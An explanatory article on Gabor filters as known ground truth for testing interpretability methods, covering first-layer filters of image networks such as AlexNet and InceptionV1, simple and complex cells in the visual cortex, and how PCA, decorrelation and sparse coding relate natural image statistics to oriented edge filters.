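# Gabor filters and the first layers of image networks as a test of interpretability methods

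## Gabor filters, convolutional layers and known answers

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. An interpretability method takes a network, usually together with the numbers the network computes on many inputs, and returns a description of some structure inside it, such as a list of features or a direction along which those numbers vary. This description is hard to check because there is usually no known answer to compare it with. Training sets a network's weights automatically, and nobody specifies beforehand what they should represent.

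The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the absence of accepted metrics among the main problems of mechanistic interpretability, and adds that it is hard to tell an accurate explanation from a story people have imposed on the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of method for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three standards. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend several indirect checks, including removing the components a method has picked out to see whether the network's behaviour changes, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds to see whether the results agree. These checks are useful, but a method can make the same mistake under every seed, and a component can affect the network's behaviour without having the function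 the method assigned to it.

Another option is to try the method on a network whose structure the experimenter already knows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a wider suite of such networks. A layer of Gabor filters is one of the simplest. A Gabor filter is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian envelope, which gives a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. It responds to edges or stripes of one orientation, frequency and phase, and a short formula gives all its weights. Image networks trained on photographs usually learn similar filters in their first layer, which makes the test less artificial.

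### What a convolutional layer computes

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small square grids of weights, and applies them to patches of the image of the same size. To apply a filter to a patch, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. This sum, called the dot product of the filter and the patch, is large when bright pixels fall on positive weights and dark pixels fall on negative or zero weights.

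Take a filter three pixels wide and three high, and a patch in which a bright area (9) gives way to a dark one (1):

```
filter           patch
 1   0  -1       9   9   1
 1   0  -1       9   9   1
 1   0  -1       9   9   1
```

Each row contributes 9×1 + 9×0 + 1×(−1) = 8, and the three rows together give 24. Other patches give other results:

| Patch | Dot product | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Bright to dark, left to right (every row 9, 9, 1) | 24 | 24 |
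| Dark to bright (every row 1, 9, 9) | −24 | 0 |
| Uniformly bright (every row 9, 9, 9) | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal edge (two rows of 9s above a row of 1s) | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge (rows 9, 9, 9; then 9, 9, 1; then 9, 1, 1) | 16 | 16 |

The last column shows the effect of the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Most convolutional layers add a learned constant, called the bias, to the dot product and then apply a ReLU or a similar function. The example omits the bias. The ReLU makes the filter one-sided, so the output is zero both for an edge of the wrong polarity and for no edge.

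The layer then moves the filter across the image and repeats the calculation at each position. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves each time. If every row of an image reads 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1, the filter fits in six horizontal positions at stride 1 and gives 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 0. At stride 2 it fits in three and gives 0, 24, 0. A larger stride requires fewer calculations, but the output locates the edge less precisely.

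Each unit of the layer, also called an output channel, applies one filter at every position in the image, and its output at a position is its activation there. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a unit responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. Alekseev and Bobe (2019) point out in *GaborNet* that this reuse also saves memory. A filter of 7×7 pixels on a colour image, with three values per pixel, has 147 weights however large the image is.

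A single activation is ambiguous. The diagonal edge in the table gives 16, and so would a vertical edge with two-thirds of the contrast. Telling them apart requires other units, with differently oriented filters applied at the same position. The list of all units' activations at one position is the activation vector, and many interpretability methods search for structure in collections of these vectors.

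### The Gabor formula

Let x and y be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the filter. The weight at that pixel is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

where x′ and y′ are the same distances measured along rotated axes:

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ
y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The cosine produces the stripes. It depends only on x′, so the brightness rises and falls along the x′ axis and stays constant along y′. The exponential is the Gaussian envelope, which equals 1 at the centre and shrinks towards 0 further out. Five parameters determine how the filter looks.

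- θ is the angle. At θ = 0 the wave runs horizontally, so the stripes stand upright and the filter responds to vertical edges. At θ = 90° the stripes lie flat. Turning the filter by 180° brings the stripes back to the same orientation, though it reverses the sign of ψ.
- λ is the wavelength, the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next. Its inverse is the frequency. A small λ makes thin, closely packed stripes that match fine detail, and a large one makes broad stripes. Alekseev and Bobe started the filters in their network at wavelengths from 4 to 16 pixels.
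- ψ is the phase, which slides the stripes sideways under a fixed envelope. At ψ = 0 a positive stripe sits in the centre with a negative one on each side, which suits a thin bright line. At 180° all the signs are reversed and the filter suits a dark line. At 90° one half is positive and the other negative, which suits an edge, and at 270° the filter suits the same edge with its light and dark sides exchanged.
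- σ is the width of the envelope across the stripes. Raising it while λ stays fixed lets more stripes show, which makes the filter more selective for frequency and vaguer about position. Alekseev and Bobe set σ to about half of λ. The envelope has then fallen to about 14% of its peak one wavelength from the centre, so roughly two full cycles are visible.
- γ is the aspect ratio. At γ = 1, the value implicit in Alekseev and Bobe's version, the envelope is round. At γ = 0.5 it extends twice as far along the stripes as across them, and the longer stripes make the filter more selective for angle.

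The toy filter above is already close to a Gabor filter. With θ = 0, λ = 4 and ψ = 90°, the cosine equals 1, 0 and −1 at x = −1, 0 and 1, which are exactly the toy weights. Multiplying by an envelope with σ = 1 and γ = 1 gives

```
0.37   0  -0.37
0.61   0  -0.61
0.37   0  -0.37
```

On the bright-to-dark patch this filter gives about 10.7 instead of 24. It still gives 0 on a uniform patch, because the positive and negative weights cancel. They cancel exactly at ψ = 90° but generally not at ψ = 0, where the central stripe can outweigh its neighbours and make the filter respond somewhat to uniform brightness. To get a pure stripe detector, an experimenter has to subtract the average weight from each weight.

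### From signal analysis to the visual cortex

The formula goes back to the physicist Dennis Gabor's 1946 work on communication. He showed that a signal of limited duration has no exact frequency, and that the shorter the signal, the larger the uncertainty in its frequency. Using mathematics from quantum theory, he found the signals that minimize the combined uncertainty in time and frequency. These are oscillations under a Gaussian envelope, which he called elementary signals. They varied only in time, not across space as images do.

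Neuroscientists arrived at a similar shape by studying the brain. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and mapped each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light can change the cell's firing. Cells in the retina have concentric fields, in which the centre and the ring around it have opposite effects. The cortical fields also had excitatory and inhibitory areas, but these were arranged very differently.

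Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, reported on 303 cortical cells from forty cats and classified 233 as simple. A simple cell's field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight parallel boundaries between them. Light anywhere in an excitatory region increases the response, light in an inhibitory region reduces it, and light over the whole field has almost no effect. From a map of the regions the experimenters could usually predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to a new shape. Turning a slit of light more than 5 to 10 degrees from its best orientation usually reduced the response greatly. For cells with just two regions, the best stationary stimulus was a boundary between light and dark placed exactly over the dividing line, which Hubel and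 Wiesel called an "edge". A convolutional unit with a Gabor filter behaves in much the same way, since it computes a weighted sum of the light and its weights map its excitatory and inhibitory regions.

They called the other 70 cells complex. These also required a stimulus at a particular orientation, but its exact position mattered much less, and maps made with small spots of light did not predict their responses. One cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees of visual angle long. Hubel and Wiesel had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli. They were less certain of the maps for those cells and allowed that some might turn out to be complex.

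The later definition of a complex cell is stricter in one respect. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (V1 is the primary visual cortex) lists phase invariance as an important property, meaning that the cell responds strongly to a grating of the right orientation over a wide range of phases. The 1962 cell just described does not fully fit this definition. It tolerated changes in the edge's position, but swapping the edge's light and dark sides (its polarity) turned the excitatory response into an inhibitory one. Descriptions of image networks usually reserve "complex" for units that tolerate changes in both position and polarity.

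In a standard model, described in *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, a simple cell applies one linear filter, while a complex cell combines the outputs of two or more filters nonlinearly. For example, we can pair the toy filter with its negative, apply the ReLU to both outputs and add the results. The sum is 24 for both a bright-to-dark edge (24 + 0) and a dark-to-bright edge (0 + 24), so it doesn't depend on polarity. Adding filters with shifted stripes also makes the response less sensitive to the edge's position.

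John Daugman connected the two lines of work in 1985. Gösta Granlund had already used a two-dimensional version of Gabor's function for image processing in 1978. Daugman proved that there is a limit to how precisely any two-dimensional filter can register position, orientation and frequency together, and that two-dimensional Gabor functions reach it. His proof concerns a complex-valued form whose real part is the cosine formula above. He also presented evidence that the receptive fields of simple cells have this shape.

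Jones and Palmer (1987) tested the idea on measurements from cats. Part of their data came from *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, for which Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) recorded the responses of 36 simple cells to drifting gratings, drawn in random order from a 16×16 array of frequencies and orientations. Jones and Palmer concluded that the Gabor function gives a "useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of simple receptive fields. A real cell, like a trained filter, can fit a Gabor function closely without being one, and only a filter computed from the formula has exactly known parameters.

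### Ground truth and recovery

Ground truth is the structure known to be in the system under test, which an experimenter compares with a method's output. *Pando* (2026) describes models that follow a known decision tree, so the ground truth there covers the models' behaviour. With computed filters, it covers the inside of the layer, down to the individual weights.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) used this second kind of answer in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They wanted to compare methods for finding tuning dimensions, which are stimulus attributes, such as edge angle, that account for much of the variation in a group of units' activations. They built a Gabor bank, a set of filters whose parameters they chose themselves, so they knew in advance that the correct answers were frequency, angle and phase. The bank had 28 filters of 7×7 pixels at stride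 2, to match the Gabor filters in the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They had no known answers for InceptionV1 itself, so they relied on hypotheses drawn from other researchers' inspection of its units.

Recovery is agreement between a method's output and the ground truth under a stated measure. The measure must be stated because the same output can pass under one measure and fail under another. Filters are commonly compared by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two filters divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for unrelated ones. If the true filter is the small Gabor filter with weights of 0.37 and 0.61, and a method returns the plain toy filter of 1s and −1s, their cosine similarity is 0.97. Under a threshold of 0.9, the method has recovered the filter, even though it has missed the envelope entirely. That is acceptable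 when testing whether the method found the right angle, but not when testing whether it found σ.

Dey and colleagues generated images along each dimension that a method returned and judged by eye, without a numerical score, which attribute was changing. They acknowledged that this is subjective and that people more readily notice a change they expect, so they published their interpretations for others to examine.

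Scoring also needs a rule for sign, because adding 180° to ψ turns a Gabor filter into its exact negative, which has a cosine similarity of −1 to the original. Many methods return directions whose sign is arbitrary, and for those it makes sense to ignore sign. In a layer with a ReLU, however, a filter and its negative are different units that respond to opposite edges, and a score that ignores sign would count one as a match for the other.

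## What the first layers of trained image networks contain

A Gabor bank can stand in for a real first layer only to the extent that the layer consists of Gabor filters. In most networks trained on photographs, a large share of the first-layer filters are Gabor filters. The rest detect colour or have shapes that no simple formula describes, and the proportions depend on the architecture and the training images.

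### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet in 2012 to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels. Each filter has separate grids of weights for red, green and blue, with 363 weights per filter. The weights start as random numbers. After training, many of the filters are oriented gratings of various angles and frequencies, with nearly the same weights in all three grids, so they largely ignore colour. Most of the others are coloured blobs.

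Krizhevsky and his co-workers split AlexNet between two GPUs (graphics processors) to train it efficiently, with 48 of the first-layer filters on each. The two halves exchanged nothing until after the second layer. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed on one GPU and low-frequency colour detectors on the other, although the two halves had the same design. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that the same division appears again when AlexNet is retrained. They also found it in other architectures with the first few layers split in two, and in models trained on Places, another collection of natural images.

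The grouping may exist even in networks without a split. The first two layers of InceptionV1 have no branches, so Voss and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between them. This method finds the main patterns in how the units of one layer connect to those of the next. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to follow frequency, which suggested that a layer with more branches would also divide by frequency. In a small model with four branches, one branch held high-frequency black-and-white filters, one held mid-frequency filters that were mostly black-and-white, and the other two held colour filters of middle and low frequency.

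Tamura (2025), in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, divided the first layer of an AlexNet variant into 32 streams of two filters each and trained 16 copies from different random starting weights. In the copy the paper describes in most detail, many filters in the first 16 streams were selective for orientation, while those in the other 16 were selective for colour. Across the 16 copies, filters in the same stream had more similar degrees of orientation selectivity than filters whose streams merged late in the network. These networks classified images less accurately than the original AlexNet.

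### The units of conv2d0

The first layer of InceptionV1, conv2d0, has 64 units with filters of 7×7 pixels. According to Dey and colleagues, Olah and colleagues (2020) sorted these units by hand into three families: Gabor filters, colour-contrast detectors and uncategorised units. The Gabor family has 28 units, 44% of the layer. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour meets another. Dey and colleagues used the same number of Gabor filters in their bank, and they expected four contrasts from the colour-contrast family: green with purple, orange with blue, green with red, and blue with red.

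The families are a working classification. Olah and colleagues judged units by their weights, by the images that excite them most and by how the next layer uses them, and spent only a few minutes on some units. They cautioned that some families might be real groupings and others merely convenient. The count of 28 Gabor filters therefore depends on human judgement about which units qualify.

That boundary is harder to draw in conv2d0 than in many other first layers. Olah and colleagues called its filters "messy" compared with the cleaner Gabor and colour-contrast filters of other models. They suspected that the training signal, which passes backwards from the network's output through every layer, had reached the early layers only weakly. InceptionV1 predates the widespread use of batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, which make deep networks easier to train. They considered this a likely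 cause but could not confirm it.

They also noticed that Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, each filter close to the negative of the other, both in InceptionV1 and in other vision models. The ReLU makes such pairs useful, and not only for telling a bright-to-dark edge from a dark-to-bright one. Take a filter with the row of weights 1, −2, 1, which detects a thin dark line, and show it a bright-to-dark edge at two positions one pixel apart:

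| Patch | Filter (1, −2, 1) after ReLU | Negative (−1, 2, −1) after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 8 |

The edge has the same polarity in both rows, but each filter responds to it at only one of the two positions. A layer with both filters responds to the edge at either position, and a complex unit in the next layer can combine the two outputs.

The filters in trained pairs are only approximate negatives of each other. In one stream of Tamura's network, both filters had an almost vertical preferred orientation (1.24° and 1.69°), but their phases differed by 153.8° rather than the 180° of exact negatives. Their responses to 1,000 images had a correlation of −0.62.

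### Fitting a Gabor function to a learned filter

Researchers can replace the judgement by eye with a measurement by fitting a Gabor function to each filter. A learned filter has its own overall strength, and its stripes need not sit in the middle of the grid, so the formula g(x, y) needs an amplitude A and a centre (x₀, y₀) in addition to its five parameters. If w(x, y) is the learned weight at a pixel, the fit looks for the parameter values that minimize

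E = Σ [w(x, y) − A · g(x − x₀, y − y₀)]²

where the sum runs over all the pixels of the filter. This is the method of least squares. Because several parameters sit inside a cosine or an exponential, there is no direct formula for the best values. A program starts from a guess and adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce E until it can find no further improvement. A bad first guess can leave it with a poor fit, so it is sensible to try several. The difference between the learned filter and the fitted function is the residual.

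As an example, we apply the procedure to the 3×3 toy filter, whose rows are all 1, 0, −1. We fit only A and σ, keeping θ = 0, λ = 4, ψ = 90° and γ = 1, with the function centred on the filter. At σ = 1 the best amplitude is 2.10, and E is 5.9% of the sum of the filter's squared weights. At σ = 2 the best amplitude is 1.23, and E falls to 0.4%. E keeps falling toward zero as σ grows, because the toy filter has no envelope, so no finite value of σ gives the best fit.

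In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) fitted Gabor functions to the first layer of a network trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small photographs in ten classes. The layer has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels, so each filter has 49 weights, and the fitted function has eight parameters. They measured each fit by the correlation between the learned and fitted weights, and kept the 48 filters with the highest correlations, which averaged 92.61%. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the fit accounts for, so a correlation of 92.61% leaves about 14% of the variation in a filter's weights unexplained.

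The figure covers only 48 of the layer's 64 filters. Among those 48, the orientations were fairly evenly spread and most of the frequencies were high. Some filters had more complex shapes that were neither Gabor functions nor plain Gaussian blobs.

The network's design also influenced the result. Bertoni and colleagues had placed an extra layer with a single 11×11 filter before the 64 filters, to imitate the cells that relay signals from the retina to the visual cortex. During training, this filter developed a centre-surround pattern, like the concentric fields of retinal cells. When they trained the same architecture without the extra layer, blobs appeared among the oriented filters.

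A close fit also doesn't show that only a Gabor function describes the filter well. One alternative is the first derivative of a Gaussian, which has one positive and one negative lobe, much like a Gabor filter at ψ = 90°. If the Gabor filter's wavelength is six times σ, its cosine similarity to the derivative of the same Gaussian is about 0.98. A learned filter that has a correlation of 0.93 with either function could be close to both.

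A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the filter has an orientation. When λ is very large compared with σ, the cosine hardly changes under the envelope, and with γ = 1 and ψ = 0 the formula gives a round blob. The fitted parameters therefore need checking as well as the correlation. In networks trained on colour images, averaging a filter's red, green and blue channels before fitting would erase an edge detector whose red weights are the exact negatives of its green ones and whose blue weights are zero.

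*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) offers indirect evidence about whether a network needs the residual. Its experiments restricted early layers to Gabor functions, so training could change the functions' parameters but not produce other shapes. The resulting networks came close to standard accuracy on several datasets and sometimes exceeded it. In the Gabor version of AlexNet, the filters again included blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes. A network can therefore classify images well without the irregular part of its early filters. However, these networks were restricted throughout training, so their later layers could adapt. Removing the residuals from a trained network might reduce accuracy more.

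### How general the features are

By 2014 the pattern was familiar enough to serve as a check on training. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, wrote that any other first-layer result on natural images raises "suspicion of poorly chosen hyperparameters or a software bug". They noted that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs appear under quite different training objectives, including some without labels. There may also be a selection effect, because if researchers treat an unusual first layer as a fault and correct it, published networks will look more alike than training alone would make them.

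Their experiment tested how useful the features learned on one task are for another. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, gave the remaining layers new random weights and trained those on B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the network trained on B, since retraining only part of a network can worsen its performance even when the task stays the same.

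The original network reached 62.5% accuracy on its 500 classes. Copying the first one or two layers from the other task left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more clearly with four to seven. The control showed that the losses at layers 3 to 5 came mostly from separating layers that had learned to work together. Specialization of the features was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7.

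Random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks because, for example, each contains several kinds of cat. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, the performance lost by transferring frozen layers grew faster with depth, reaching 25% at the last layer tested, against 8% for the random halves. When they replaced the first one or two layers with untrained random filters, accuracy fell quickly, and it was near chance from three layers on. So the learned first-layer features were much more useful than arbitrary ones, at least in this architecture. The test does not separate the contribution of the Gabor filters from that of the colour blobs.

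### Where the pattern weakens

AlexNet and InceptionV1 have large first-layer filters, but the VGG networks of 2014 use filters of 3×3 pixels from the first layer on. Three pixels are too few to hold a full cycle of any wavelength above three pixels, or to identify the wavelength of a simple edge filter. At θ = 0 and ψ = 90°, the cosine at the three pixels of a row is 1, 0, −1 for λ = 4 and about 0.71, 0, −0.71 for λ = 8. Adjusting the amplitude A removes this difference, so every wavelength above two pixels fits equally well. Such a filter can still detect an edge and have a definite angle, but a method could not recover its frequency from the weights.

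The training images also affect what the first layer learns. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), networks trained on CIFAR-10 developed first-layer filters with patches of opposing colours and no oriented Gabor patterns. A Fourier transform broke each filter down into gratings, and the filter's score was the strength of the strongest grating divided by the average. Filters trained by backpropagation, the standard method, scored 1.99 (standard deviation 0.52) and untrained random filters scored 1.73 (standard deviation 0.45), so the two groups overlap heavily. The score is an imperfect test, since a narrow Gaussian envelope spreads a real Gabor filter over many gratings and lowers its ratio, but it agrees with the description of the filters as colour patches.

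The paper describes this result as consistent with training on CIFAR-10. The dataset cannot be the whole explanation, because Bertoni and colleagues obtained Gabor-like filters from the same photographs. They used a different architecture and removed the colour, which ruled out colour-opponent filters.

Gabor-like edge detectors also appear among larger filters. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34, a widely used image classifier, by function, and these detectors form one class. A version trained only on another model's graded outputs, without class labels, had smoother filters than the ordinary network, meaning that neighbouring weights were more alike. When training also used class labels, the filters were about as smooth as the ordinary network's by this measure.

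Many newer convolutional networks use depthwise layers, in which each filter processes a single channel instead of combining all of them. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million 7×7 depthwise filters from trained networks and grouped them by shape with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The main groups were centre-surround patterns, crosses, and the first and second derivatives of a difference of Gaussians (a narrow Gaussian minus a broad one). These groups covered 97% of the filters in a small ConvNeXt V2 model, but only 57% in ConvMixer. The criterion was fairly loose, since a 7×7 filter counted as classified if its cosine similarity to a reconstructed shape exceeded 0.7.

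These depthwise filters all come from later layers, so they are not exceptions to the usual content of first layers. The categories also overlap. The first derivative has a positive lobe beside a negative one, and the second has a central stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign. Another researcher might therefore call many of these filters Gabor-like. The centre-surround patterns and crosses are further from the Gabor formula because they have no single orientation.

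Babaiee and colleagues wrote that they left out the first layer because it learns Gabor-like filters. They cited AlexNet for this, but its first layer works differently from that of the newer networks. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap. ConvNeXt's are 4 pixels wide and also move 4 pixels at a time, which cuts the image into separate patches. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, often 16×16 pixels each. They begin with the same kind of operation as ConvNeXt, called a patch embedding.

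When patches don't overlap, each filter is applied to a given part of the image in only one alignment. If an edge moves two pixels within its patch, it falls on different weights, and no neighbouring position of the filter restores the old alignment. The layer therefore needs filters with different phases or centres to detect the edge wherever it falls. A 4×4 filter also has little more room for a full cycle than a 3×3 one. A 16×16 patch can hold several cycles, so size alone would not prevent a vision transformer from learning Gabor filters.

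## How the statistics of natural images lead to oriented edge filters

Gabor-like filters also appear when an algorithm learns from photographs without labels, so part of the explanation must lie in the photographs themselves. Unlike random pixels, nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, which accounts for the stripes of a Gabor filter. Photographs also contain edges, which account for the filter's limited extent.

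### Correlation and the power spectrum

If one pixel of a photograph is bright, its neighbour is probably bright too, because both usually show the same surface. The covariance of two pixels measures this tendency. To compute it, one subtracts each pixel's mean brightness, multiplies the two remainders, and averages the product over many image patches. The covariance is large for neighbours and falls with distance.

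A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of sinusoidal gratings, each with its own frequency, orientation, amplitude and phase. The power at a frequency is the squared amplitude, and the power spectrum lists the power at every frequency. In photographs, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so power falls roughly as 1/f², and doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Coarse variation, such as a bright sky above dark ground, therefore accounts for most of the variance in a photograph, and fine detail for very little.

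### Why principal components are gratings

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by directions, in order of the variance they explain. Let x be the list of a patch's pixel values, with the mean of each pixel subtracted. PCA finds the direction w, of length 1, along which the dot product of w and x varies most from patch to patch. It then finds the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to w, and continues until there are as many directions as pixels. If C is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of pixels, these directions are the patterns that satisfy

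C w = v w

where v is the variance along w. In other words, multiplying a principal component by C changes its size and leaves its shape alone.

An edge or a surface can fall anywhere in a randomly chosen patch, so the statistics of photographs are roughly the same at every position. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on the displacement d between them and can be written c(d). In one dimension, multiplying a grating by C gives

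Σ c(d) cos(2πf(x + d)) = [Σ c(d) cos(2πfd)] · cos(2πfx)

where both sums run over d. The sine terms cancel because c(d) equals c(−d). The factor in square brackets does not depend on x, so the grating keeps its shape and is a principal component. The factor itself is the power at frequency f. Because c(d) does not single out any position, nothing in it can confine the grating to one part of the patch. The argument is exact only if the patch wraps around, with its right side joined to its left. In a real patch the borders distort the gratings somewhat.

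A ring of four pixels is enough to show this. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, covariance 0.5 with each of its two neighbours, and covariance 0.25 with the pixel opposite.

| Pattern | Pattern multiplied by C | Principal component? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 | Yes, variance 2.25 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.75, 0, −0.75, 0 | Yes, variance 0.75 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0.75, 0, −0.75 | Yes, variance 0.75 |
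| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | Yes, variance 0.25 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 | No |

The pattern in the bottom row is a small edge filter, and multiplying it by C spreads it over the whole ring. The two patterns with variance 0.75 are the same grating at different phases. Because their variances are equal, PCA can return any two orthogonal mixtures of them, so the phase of the gratings it returns is arbitrary. In two dimensions, gratings of different orientations can also have equal variances, and their mixtures may look more like a checkerboard than stripes.

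Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, computed the 64 principal components of 8×8 patches from natural scenes. The components were not localised, and the vast majority did not resemble any known receptive field in the visual cortex. The first few looked oriented only because each consisted of a small number of low-frequency gratings. Noise with the same amplitude spectrum but random phases gave components that looked identical, so PCA produces the same stripes whether or not the images contain edges.

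### What decorrelation leaves open

One might still hope that some other method based on covariance would produce localised filters. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain why covariance cannot settle the matter. Let W be a matrix with one filter in each row, so that u = Wx lists the filters' outputs for a patch. The outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1 whenever

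WᵀW = C⁻¹

Many matrices satisfy this equation. If W does, so does RW for any rotation R, because the rotation cancels in the product. Rescaled principal components are one solution.

Requiring W to be symmetric gives another solution, which Bell and Sejnowski call ZCA. For the ring of four pixels, its filters are 1.24, −0.33, 0.09, −0.33 and three shifted copies. Each filter has a positive centre and negative neighbours, a little like the concentric receptive fields of retinal cells. On photographs, the centre of a ZCA filter is a single pixel wide. These filters are commonly used to whiten images, which means removing the correlations between pixels and so flattening the power spectrum.

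Decorrelation is thus compatible with both gratings that fill the patch and spots one pixel wide. A Gabor filter lies between these extremes, and choosing it requires information beyond the covariance.

### What edges add

At a sharp edge, gratings of many frequencies line up in phase. The power spectrum contains their amplitudes but not their phases, so it does not record the alignment. Bell and Sejnowski point out that an image without its phase information looks like noise, while an image with its amplitudes flattened is still recognisable.

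Edges also take up only a small part of most images. In the row of pixels 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the differences between neighbouring pixels are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, so a set of small local filters gives one nonzero output out of seven. Describing the same row with gratings requires nonzero amounts at all the available frequencies, which are one, two, three and four cycles per row. The local description is sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are zero or nearly zero.

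Kurtosis is a common measure of sparsity. For an output u with mean zero, it is

k = E(u⁴) / E(u²)² − 3

where E stands for the average over many patches. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 0. An output that is 0 in 90% of patches and +1 or −1 equally often in the rest has a kurtosis of 7.

A filter that covers a whole patch adds up the effects of many unrelated surfaces and edges. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so the outputs of large gratings are less sparse than those of local filters. Oriented filters also make the representation sparser, because an edge usually continues for several pixels. A filter elongated along the edge can represent the whole stretch with one number, while small round filters would need several.

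### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field turned this idea into a learning algorithm. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of dictionary elements:

I(x, y) ≈ Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, φᵢ is a dictionary element (a pattern as large as the patch), and aᵢ is the coefficient, the amount of that element in this particular patch. The algorithm learns the elements by minimizing

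E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σ S(aᵢ/s)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over all pixels. The second is the sparsity penalty, summed over all coefficients. The constant β sets the penalty's weight, and the constant s sets its scale. Without the reconstruction error, the algorithm could minimize E by setting every coefficient to zero.

Olshausen and Field tried three functions for S(z), |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²), and got similar results with all three. Each function gives a lower total penalty when activity is concentrated in few coefficients. For instance, the pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their penalties are 1 and 1.41 with |z|, and 0.69 and 0.81 with log(1 + z²).

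Learning alternates between the coefficients and the dictionary. For each patch, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts the coefficients in the direction that reduces E:

change in aᵢ ∝ bᵢ − Σ Gᵢⱼ aⱼ − (β/2s) S′(aᵢ/s)

The number bᵢ is the dot product of element i and the patch, so an element that matches the patch receives a push upwards. Gᵢⱼ is the dot product of elements i and j. The middle term reduces a coefficient when overlapping elements already account for the same part of the patch, and the last term pulls the coefficient towards zero. Once the coefficients have settled, the algorithm changes the dictionary:

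change in φᵢ(x, y) = η · average of aᵢ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]

where Î is the reconstructed patch and η is a small constant. An element that was active while part of the patch remained unexplained thus takes on some of the unexplained pattern. The algorithm also has to control the length of each element. Otherwise it could make the elements ever larger and the coefficients ever smaller, which would reduce the penalty without making the code any sparser. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths so that all coefficients kept equal variance.

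Their data came from ten 512×512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They multiplied the amplitude at each frequency by f · exp(−(f/200)⁴), with f in cycles per picture. The factor f cancels the 1/f fall in amplitude, which would otherwise make the squared error depend mostly on low frequencies. The exponential removes the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid causes artefacts.

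The algorithm then learned 192 elements from 16×16 patches, starting from random values. It updated the dictionary after every 100 patches and reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates. Apart from the low-frequency elements, the vast majority were well localised. They were also oriented and selective for scale, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales.

The learned dictionary elements had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, compared with 7.0 for the random starting dictionary. The penalty makes coefficients sparse whatever the dictionary contains, which is why even the random dictionary's value is well above zero. The rise from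 7.0 to 20 is therefore better evidence of learning than the final value alone.

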